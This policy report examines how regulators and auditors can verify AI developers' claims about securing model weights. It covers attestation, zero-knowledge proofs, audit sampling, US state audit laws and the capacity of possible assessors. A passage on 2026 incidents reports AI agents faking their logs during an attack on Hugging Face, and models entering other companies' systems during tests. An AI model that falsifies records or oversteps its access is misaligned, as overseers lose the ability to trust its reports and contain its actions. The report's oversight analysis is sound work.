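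Researchers have begun to use the technique to test AI models. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a developer and an auditor load a model and a set of tests into protected hardware, which runs the tests and signs the results for a public registry. The researchers built a prototype using Meta's Llama 3.1. Baker and colleagues also mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that attestation was one to four years away from being able to confirm that a developer had trained, tested and deployed the same model. It left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

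Recent attacks strengthen that doubt. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract secrets from the protected hardware in current Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, one attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Intel says in its *TEE.fail* notice (2025) that the hardware is not meant to stop such physical attacks, and AMD took the same position. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

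Guarding the building isn't always enough, because some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that succeeded against an older generation of AMD processors. Engineers often can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

These attacks matter especially to regulators because the company making the claim often owns the machine or can get physical access to it. An attestation report is designed to show that a chip is genuine, not who has the machine. Sakurai proposes that each organisation sign a certificate for its own chips, so an outsider can confirm who manages a given machine. Checking the certificate takes only a few milliseconds. But the proposal assumes the organisation is trustworthy and keeps attackers away from its hardware. *PAL*M*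 (2026), a scheme for attesting facts about large models, also excludes physical attacks.

Attestation is therefore useful for catching mistakes and for showing that a remote intruder hasn't replaced the approved software. It provides much less assurance if the developer is dishonest or a state has recruited a data centre technician.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of convincing someone that a public statement is true while keeping the evidence private, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains. A developer could seal its register of weights with a hash and then prove that every entry in the sealed register is marked as encrypted, without showing the regulator any of the entries.

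*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents a system for auditing AI software with zero-knowledge proofs and finds that full zero-knowledge auditing is best suited to on-demand audits. Auditors still have to decide whether the facts the system proves amount to legal compliance.

Zero-knowledge proofs about an AI model itself take a lot of computing. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that developers can prove how they trained "useful, albeit limited, models". *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls zero-knowledge proofs "prohibitive" and describes protected hardware as the efficient alternative. According to *ZK-SR117*, systems that prove a model's fairness have worked on models with tens of millions of parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models.

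The computation needed for a proof probably wouldn't be the main obstacle for security claims, since a register is far smaller than a model. The bigger problem is that a proof covers only the data that goes into it. If an engineer left a copy of the weights off the register, the developer could still produce a valid proof about all the others.

### Published test results

A developer can also publish the date, scope and result of a simulated attack while keeping the method and the team's notes secret. For example, it might disclose that an outside team started with an ordinary engineer's account, spent six weeks trying to copy the weights and failed. The SEC similarly lets companies describe a breach without technical details that might hinder their response.

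Test results are weaker evidence when the company chooses which ones to publish. It could commission five tests and announce only the one it passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that developers' own reports of their models' test results provide "very little confidence" without other evidence, and there is no reason to trust self-reported security tests more. A regulator could make selective reporting harder by requiring developers to register each test before it begins, so that a missing result would be obvious.

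A published failure can also help attackers by confirming that a way in exists. The developer should report the failure to the regulator immediately but could wait to tell the public until it has fixed the problem.

### Checking one claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that "every stored copy of the weights is registered and encrypted". This claim combines two measures that Samwald and colleagues list in the EU Code. It is slightly stricter than the Code, which requires encryption (with at least 256-bit security) only "as appropriate".

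To verify the claim, the assessor must confirm that the copies on the register are encrypted, and then use a different check to confirm that the register includes every copy.

For the first part, the developer freezes the register on a given date and sends its hash to the regulator. The assessor visits the developer, randomly picks copies from the register and tries to open them without a key. The assessor also checks where the developer keeps the keys and who can use them, since encryption offers little protection if hundreds of employees can decrypt the file.

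The second part is much harder. Baker and colleagues observe that stored data is harder to account for than AI chips because it takes up little physical space. The assessor can't find an unlisted copy by reading the register, so the search has to start from a separate list of all the machines and storage accounts that could hold one, including backups and rented servers. Software can search these for files with the same hash as the weights. But a compressed or slightly altered copy has a different hash, so the software should also look for unusually large files that nobody can explain.

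Each audience needs a different amount of detail:

| | Assessor | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Every entry, read on the premises | Its hash, date and number of copies | That a register exists, and the date of the review |
| Encryption | Settings, location of keys, people who can use them | Method, number of copies tested and failures | Kind of encryption |
| Search for missing copies | List of machines and full results | How the assessor chose machines, how many, and what the search found | Scope of the search and whether it found any |
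| Problems | Exact location and cause | Type, seriousness and deadline for repair | General description after the repair |

This arrangement would fit the EU Code fairly well, because signatories promise to send the AI Office an unredacted description of their security measures, not the register itself. If the assessor reported something suspicious, officials could inspect the relevant entries on the premises.

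Even if the claim is completely true, it covers only stored copies, so a regulator should ask separately about weights in use.

### How much can a sample miss?

An assessor who cannot examine every machine by hand can check a random sample. Suppose 10,000 machines could hold weights and 1 per cent of them break the rule. Each randomly chosen machine has about a 99 per cent chance of being compliant, so the chance that 300 of them all are is roughly 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The assessor therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

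The same sample is far less useful for finding a rare violation. If ten machines break the rule, the chance of finding any of them falls to about 26 per cent. If only one does, the chance is 300 in 10,000, or 3 per cent. The assessor would need to check 9,500 machines to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. An assessor who checked a fresh sample of 300 every month would have only about a 31 per cent chance of finding it within a year, even if nobody moved the copy.

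A clean sample is good evidence that a developer isn't widely neglecting its own rule, but very weak evidence that no single copy has been forgotten, and a state attacker may need only one. The calculation also assumes that the assessor chooses the machines, that the developer has no time to clean them up, and that the list is complete, since a machine missing from the list can't be selected.

An automated search can help because it can cover all 10,000 machines. The assessor could test the search by hiding harmless dummy files on some machines and counting how many the search finds. This would show whether the search works on ordinary machines, but not whether it would find a copy that a skilled administrator had hidden.

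A better long-term solution may be to make hidden copies useless to thieves. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features in AI chips, or devices that monitor data passing between chips, might one day let outsiders verify that every copy is encrypted and that only approved chips can decrypt it. Someone who stole a hidden copy would still need a way to decrypt it. But the chips would have to withstand physical attacks much better than current ones do.

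### Which claims can each method reach?

The methods work best for claims that a control exists. They become less useful the more a claim depends on people, unknown attackers or proof that something never happened.

| Method | A control exists | A control works | Defences stop a named attacker | No breach has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted assessor | Yes | Yes, if the assessor can test it | Expert judgement only | Only that a search found no evidence |
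| Inspection on the premises | Yes | Partly, through demonstrations | No | Only what the logs show |
| Sealed records | Only what the developer recorded at the time | Only earlier test results | No | Can expose logs altered after sealing |
| Remote attestation | Yes, for software on a given machine | Partly | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the underlying records are true | No | No | No |
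| Published test results | Partly | Yes, for the attack tested | Partly, if the testers resembled the attacker | No |

A regulator can learn more by combining these methods. If a developer seals its records before an assessor arrives, it can't rewrite them during the visit. The assessor can then check whether the records match the real machines, which a hash or a mathematical proof can't do. But combining methods doesn't help much with a claim that a developer can stop a named attacker, because checking that claim still depends on expert judgement.

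Claims that no breach has occurred might become easier to check if developers kept better records of what leaves their systems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI computers in a way that the operator can't tamper with. The record is meant for verifying how a developer uses its chips, but it might also reveal a large, unexplained transfer of weights. It wouldn't detect someone who physically removed a disk, and the recording equipment would need protection, because a spy who controlled it could see everything that passed through.

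## What do laws ask of independent assessors?

Most ways of checking a security claim without exposing the defences require an expert to visit the developer, read its records and report a conclusion. Illinois is the first state to make frontier developers hire such an expert. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the votes as 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. In September California passed two laws about AI auditors, and six companies promised the White House they would use an outside auditor.

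### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same large frontier developers as California's SB 53 and requires them to publish much the same framework. From 1 January 2028, each developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could arrive well after that date.

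The audit covers the security of model weights, because the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights and the developer must comply with it. The same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor should in principle also compare the developer's blog posts and interviews with its practice. But the auditor measures the developer against commitments it wrote itself, the same weakness that let PwC approve Facebook's privacy controls. The auditor must also write a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which gives a thorough auditor some room to criticise a framework whose commitments are too weak.

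The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention interviewing engineers or testing security by trying to steal the weights, so a developer could argue that "materials" means only documents and records.

Engineers who want to help the auditor also lack clear protection. The Act's whistleblower section protects staff who report to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor. Other Illinois law might protect an engineer who told the auditor about an unregistered copy of the weights.

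Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain one occasionally, perhaps by subpoena. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

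The law doesn't penalize a developer for a bad report or require it to follow the auditor's recommendations. However, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a critical report could give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a lawsuit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit. Developers therefore have good reason to commission the audit, but also to choose a lenient auditor and redact heavily.

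### California regulates the auditors

California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary official status for assessors, "independent verification organization", but the state doesn't require developers to undergo an audit. By 2028 California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for awarding the status, including technical expertise and independence from the company under assessment. Each organisation with the status must then report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company.

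A developer may still benefit from hiring an independent assessor. If someone sues the developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. This gives developers a modest incentive to commission audits, but it also modestly encourages assessors to sell reassuring ones.

AB 1405 is stricter, since from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows the security section of its SB 53 framework would probably qualify. The auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and neither California law requires anyone to send it to the state.

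The report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. This is one of the most useful rules in these texts, because readers can then give a clean result much less weight if, for example, the auditor never saw the backup servers.

California also requires auditors to keep, for ten years, the documents that support their findings. That could conflict with the Illinois law, which lets a developer forbid the auditor to retain anything. An auditor that wanted to do one audit for both states might leave the evidence in a locked archive at the developer and keep only a hash of each file, but it is unclear whether California would accept that as keeping the documents.

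The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and said a registry without them would "breed distrust". The final law only partly addresses her objection, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". For the security of model weights, auditors can at least start from RAND's list of SL3 controls.

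Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards compulsory audits and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

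The one-page accord commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The controls concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) lists cybersecurity as an area in which to monitor models, but doesn't mention theft of model weights. A company could keep every promise in the accord without letting an outsider examine how it guards its weights.

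The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and nobody can enforce it in court. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December, and that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a first board review of their compliance by 31 January 2027.

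| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | They have promised one |
| Does it cover the security of weights? | Yes, as the framework describes it | Not mentioned | Yes, if state law makes the controls necessary | Not mentioned |
| Who chooses and pays the assessor? | Developer | Assessed company may pay | Audited company may pay | Developer chooses; payment not mentioned |
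| What access does the assessor get? | All materials reasonably necessary | No guarantee | No guarantee, but the report must list gaps | No guarantee |
| Who gets the report? | Developer; redacted copy for the state and public | Not specified | Audited company | Board committee |
| What follows a bad finding? | Possible lawsuit over the violation | Nothing automatic | Auditor suggests remedies where appropriate | Board committee ensures repairs |

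### Grades of assurance

An Illinois auditor could spend either two weeks reading policies or six months testing systems, and in both cases report that the developer had "substantially complied". Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels would help readers tell such reports apart. The levels range from time-limited audits to continuous checking, and each requires deeper access than the one below it.

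A developer might claim that no engineer acting alone can copy the weights. In a level 1 audit, an assessor might be able to say that the company's policies and the records it supplied were consistent with the claim. In a level 2 audit, the assessor might choose which logs to read and watch an engineer try to start a transfer, and could then say that the control worked in those cases. A level 3 audit would support a broader conclusion about the company's systems, but only a level 4 audit could rule out that managers had concealed a second route to the weights.

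The access Illinois guarantees would support a level 1 audit and perhaps part of level 2. The state could improve its audits with little extra work by requiring auditors to report the level they reached for each claim, since they already have to describe their method and the information they reviewed. Even a level 4 audit would mainly establish that the company was describing its defences truthfully. A different kind of expert would have to judge whether those defences would stop a foreign intelligence service.

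### Who pays, and who controls the report?

All three state laws let the audited company pay its auditor. Illinois and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on the result, which rules out the crudest kind of pressure. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, and none of the three laws requires a developer to change auditors after a set number of years.

The laws also differ on other business between the auditor and the developer. Illinois bans an auditor if either company has a "financial interest" in the other, but doesn't define the term. It clearly covers shares, while a large consulting contract is debatable. AB 1405 is broader and bans any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It also bans auditors from judging their own work, and from assigning anyone to the audit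 who helped run the audited controls as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit. An earlier draft would have also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward.

Accenture is an obvious test case for rules on assessors' independence. Anthropic chose the consulting firm as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside the company with employee-like access, and is paying for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a different standard, under which evaluators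 shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could meet Anthropic's standard, since it would survive losing one client, but still fail the letter's.

Control over publication has been more contentious. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*) that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI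 said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who moves on to a rival would take a lot of knowledge with them. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The bar would protect secrets but make comparison harder, because an assessor who has seen how only one developer guards its weights can't easily tell whether the method is unusually weak. Observers are worse for an investigation, because engineers will be less frank in front of a colleague who reports to management.

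Nobody has settled who is liable for a careless audit report. The Illinois Act's penalties fall on developers, so an auditor who overlooked an obvious security flaw would face no penalty under the Act. Under AB 1405, California can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The developer might sue its auditor for breach of contract, but it is unlikely to do so because a report was too favorable. Members of the public harmed by a stolen model would have a stronger motive to sue, but their case would be much harder to win. Full liability to the public could also drive out the small non-profits that do much of this work, so a duty to keep evidence, backed by the threat of losing the right to audit, is probably a better first step.

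The state could most directly remedy a developer's influence over its auditor by choosing the auditor itself and paying with money collected from developers. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running its Act, so it has a way to collect the money, but legislators would have to change the rule that the developer hires the auditor. A weaker version would let the developer choose but give the state a veto, as the FTC usually has under its newer orders.

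### Embedded evaluators since September

Amodei pledged on 12 September to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. The argument also applies to model weights, which a thief can take at any stage. Apollo does this work itself, so it has an interest in the outcome.

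On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Security specialists disagreed about how much METR's six-person team could do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the step "the best news I've seen all week", while Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell is probably right about a full audit, but six people can still test a few important claims properly if they choose them well.

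OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with assessors. Whoever is right, evaluators learn less from staff who think they could be fired for talking to them.

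On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they were given less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is much easier to fulfil than Altman's promise.

These evaluators mostly study how models behave. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. That approach would suit security well, but the paper is about models that secretly work against their developers. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's account could still usefully check how close that account gets to the model weights.

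### What the 2026 incidents teach about assessors

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR must have seen detailed records of what the agents did, because it discovered that they had faked some of their logs. But METR called its investigation brief, and the work began after the attack was over. An assessor who arrives afterwards depends largely on what the company recorded and hands over. Faked logs make those records less reliable, and METR may have missed some of them.

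For later investigations, METR proposes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide. The same approach would work after a theft of weights, and the interviews would be most useful if an intruder had altered the logs.

Outside testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Models from Meta and Google entered other companies' systems during tests run with Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models' security. These incidents alone don't establish who was at fault. A tester may build the test environment while the developer supplies the model and its permissions, and a mistake by either could let the model reach systems outside the test.

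Testing whether someone can steal a model's weights carries a similar danger, because a successful attempt creates another copy. The developer and the tester should agree beforehand where that copy may go, who will delete it and who can stop the test. They could use a dummy file of the same size instead of the real weights. SB 813 requires California to consider an assessor's "lapses in cybersecurity" when deciding whether to withdraw its official status. Illinois leaves an auditor's security to the rules the developer sets, so a developer with poor security may well set poor rules for its auditor.

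## Who is competent to judge resistance to state attackers?

Few of the bodies that check developers' security claims appear to know enough about foreign intelligence services to judge whether a developer's defences would stop an attack by one.

### What a judge would need

A competent judge would need five things:

- up-to-date knowledge of how state services break into organisations;
- skill with the computer systems that train and run large AI models;
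- access to the developer's systems and staff;
- independence from the developer, and from anyone else who would gain from a particular verdict;
- the ability to keep what it learns safe.

Governments keep much of the knowledge about state operations secret. RAND's 2024 list of attack methods includes a few for which it had no public evidence, because several experts told RAND that states had used them. A judge without such contacts might never think to test for those methods. RAND also wants a developer's own security team to have experience of dealing with state attackers before the developer claims SL4, the lower of the two security levels meant for such attackers. The people checking that claim should presumably have at least as much experience.

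Ordinary security experience doesn't fully transfer to AI either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* warns that monitoring tools that work on office networks may not cope with the volume of data in AI data centres. Containing an intrusion can also mean losing expensive computing time. An assessor who had only worked for banks might demand a monitoring tool that can't handle that much data, or believe a developer who wrongly claims that no tool can.

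The table gives rough ratings of the main candidates, judged from public information. The last column shows who can act on a false claim.

| Candidate | State operations | AI infrastructure | Access | Independence | Secrecy | Legal power over claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Little sign | Little sign | Reports only | Good | Fair | Receives reports; Attorney General can sue |
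| New York's DIGIT | Little sign | Unknown | Filings and reports | Good | Fair | Yes |
| EU AI Office and its advisers | Limited | Growing | Can demand it | Good | Fair | Yes |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Through other agencies | Good on models, developing on data centres | Voluntary | Fair | Good | No |
| US National Security Agency | Excellent | Fair | Voluntary | Weak | Good | No |
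| UK AI Security Institute | Through other agencies | Good on models | Voluntary | Good | Good | No |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Excellent | Fair | Voluntary | Fair | Good | No |
| Private security firms | Varies | Good at a few | By contract | Weak | Varies | No |
| Developers | Limited | Excellent | Complete | None | The point in dispute | No |

### The authorities with legal power

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) notes that California's Office of Emergency Services houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the central hub for the state government's cybersecurity work. The Center's staff probably understand how intruders behave, but their job is to coordinate and share information, and nothing suggests they could examine an AI developer's data centre.

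The committee's analysis lists no money for the office's new duties. It includes a California Department of Justice estimate of eight posts and about $2 million a year for lawyers, analysts, IT specialists, legal secretaries and outside consultants. That estimate may be too high, because it covers reviewing incident reports, which the final law leaves to the Office of Emergency Services. An SL4 attacker on RAND's scale can spend five times the estimated annual amount on a single operation.

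New York's DIGIT will evaluate large developers, monitor their compliance and publish annual reports, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). By early December 2026, less than a month before the law takes effect, no director, staffing figure or budget for DIGIT appeared to be public. Its parent department usually investigates phishing cases, which would teach DIGIT's staff little about an intelligence service that can tamper with hardware before delivery.

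The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers and the most staff of the three. The European Commission says the office employs more than 125 people, but they include lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and only one of the office's six units is devoted to AI safety.

The EU's AI Office was slow to fill its senior technical posts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the job of safety unit head had been vacant from the Office's creation in June 2024 until Matthieu Delescluse's appointment. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy. The Office still had no lead scientific adviser then, seven months after Euronews (2025) described the advertisement for the job.

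Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, now has that job. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he will support the scientific assessment of general-purpose models, along with work on innovation and testing. However, someone can be very good at measuring what a model does without knowing how a spy would steal it.

The Office can also consult its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of whom are academics. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists "provider cybersecurity" among the panel's fields, alongside subjects such as model evaluation and measuring computing power. The panel's special meeting on 9 October 2026 was about loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself, not theft.

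Panel members have signed confidentiality declarations, but these don't entitle them to receive secrets from an intelligence service. They also come from dozens of countries, including the United States, Canada and Ukraine, so it would be very difficult to give them all the same classified briefing.

### The agencies that know more

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already works with the main American developers. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test unreleased models, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. These assessments examined the models' capabilities and security, which is different from checking whether an intruder could copy the weights from the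 company's servers.

CAISI's work is moving closer to the question of resistance to state attackers. In July it presented a framework for an AI data centre security standard at a workshop (agenda in NIST 2026). An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence agencies, gave the opening remarks. NIST, the federal standards body that hosts CAISI, has also drafted basic security recommendations for AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

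This could fill a gap. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 specialists, found that AI data centres had no security standard of their own. But CAISI can't require a developer to follow a standard or to let anyone in to check.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is a leading state service that breaks into foreign networks, so it knows how such services operate. It also protects the US government's most sensitive systems. Its AI Security Center describes AI security as protecting models and training data from attack, theft and damage.

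President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a larger role on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, says the order lets the government test powerful new models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. The order also sets up a classified process for measuring what models can do. Developers take part voluntarily because Congress hasn't authorised a compulsory review, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*.

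This review, too, appears to focus on the dangers of a model rather than the security of its weights. Outsiders can't be certain because, according to Semafor, the White House doesn't plan to publish the details of its framework for evaluating cyber risks. Semafor's columnist doubted that there was much to hide yet. If he is right, there may be no secret test of developers' defences yet.

Britain has a promising pair of organisations. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The NCSC publishes a Cyber Assessment Framework for essential services, and a speaker from the University of Bristol told the NIST workshop about adopting it for a large AI supercomputer. So AI engineers can work with a framework written by people who study state attackers. But neither body can compel an American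 developer to show it anything.

### Private firms and developers

At least one private firm, Irregular, understands the RAND scale unusually well. Its *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that Dan Lahav, the firm's chief executive, co-wrote the 2024 study. Irregular also tests models for developers, so if it graded their security it would be judging its own customers.

Commercial tests also cannot reproduce advanced state techniques, according to an undated essay published by the think tank IFP and written by contributors to the RAND study. Testing firms can hire former intelligence officers, but those officers' knowledge goes out of date and they are still bound by secrecy.

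Developers have hired experienced security staff and talk to former officials. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) thanks people including OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. It borrows the US government's rules for rooms that hold top-secret material, but makes the company's own security chief or site security manager responsible for accrediting the rooms. That may be practical for a voluntary standard, but a regulator would still need someone else to confirm that the rooms were secure.

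### Authority in one place, knowledge in another

A developer might tell the AI Office that its defences could stop a foreign intelligence service, and support this with a report from hired testers who failed to break in. The Office can demand the full report, fine the company for a misleading answer and perhaps run its own test, but it would struggle to judge whether the testers had used the methods such a service uses today. The NSA could probably judge this within days, but it would see the report only if the developer, or a government that had obtained it, shared it.

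California and New York face the same difficulty and have less access. Their lawyers could use documents to prove that a company had hidden a failed test, but would find it much harder to prove that a test the company passed was too easy.

There are good reasons for this division. Most democracies don't want spies supervising private companies, and a company can challenge a civilian regulator's decision in court much more easily than a secret assessment. But as a result, a regulator with the power to punish false claims may be unable to recognise them.

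### The trouble with asking a spy agency

An intelligence service has its own interests in AI developers. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the NSA was discussing access to advanced models with the industry, after months of internal debate about its role in American AI competitiveness. The agency wouldn't disclose whether any developer had given it an unreleased model. An agency that wants a company's best model has a reason to soften a harsh verdict on its security to stay on good terms with the company.

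An intelligence agency may also want to keep some weaknesses secret. If the NSA knows of an unreported flaw in a widely used network device, it might be using that flaw to spy on foreign governments. Telling a developer would help protect the model weights, but the manufacturer might then fix the flaw everywhere. Using the flaw in a test could also expose it. The agency might therefore test a developer without its best tools, and passing that test would not show that the developer could withstand a full state attack.

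Despite these conflicts, the NSA could still be a useful judge. It has a strong interest in keeping American model weights away from Russia and China, so it would probably look hard for weaknesses. The bigger worry is that it might not tell a state regulator or the public everything it found. A regulator that received only the word "adequate" couldn't tell what the agency had left out.

### American secrets and European regulators

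The AI Office may also never see evidence that relies on US classified information. The leading developers are American, and the EU Code lets signatories redact such material where the law requires.

A developer might say that American agencies have tested its defences and were satisfied. The Office should give this little weight unless it can learn who did the testing, how long they had and what they tried. It could ask an intelligence service in France, Germany or the Netherlands for help instead, since these countries also track Russian and Chinese hackers. But an American company and its government may not want a foreign service studying the company's network, because even allies spy on each other.

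Europeans may also want to know whether a developer could keep out US government hackers. RAND's top class of attacker covers the world's most capable states, which surely include the United States. No American agency could credibly answer that question for a European regulator.

### Can anyone certify SL4 or SL5?

RAND's study called deciding which real systems meet its security levels a "challenging and even controversial task". Its experts agreed more easily on which measures to include than on which ones matter most. If an assessor found nine-tenths of the SL4 measures in place, they therefore couldn't give a widely accepted estimate of how much protection the company had lost by skipping the rest.

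Experts disagree on some very basic choices. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Some also considered limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights an excellent way to stop theft, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

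Later work has made SL5 more concrete but has not settled how to certify it. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the March 2026 draft standard, brings together developers, data centre operators, chip companies and national security figures, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

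The draft would keep the weights in enclosures on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent an intruder from sending out the very large weight files, even after getting past every other defense. An assessor could check that limit fairly directly.

But the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings, chips and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against the strongest states. An assessor could confirm that a developer had followed version 0.1 of the standard, but that wouldn't certify that the developer had reached SL5.

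RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) appears much more optimistic. It argues that companies or governments could build SL5 facilities today with proven technology. The design splits a data centre into isolated parts, connects them with devices that let data flow in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

However, these facilities would only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and tightly restricted entry. A developer would still have to train the model elsewhere, where a thief could steal the weights. RAND recommends the facilities for uses such as national security and emergency response, and suggests starting work on detailed designs and prototypes.

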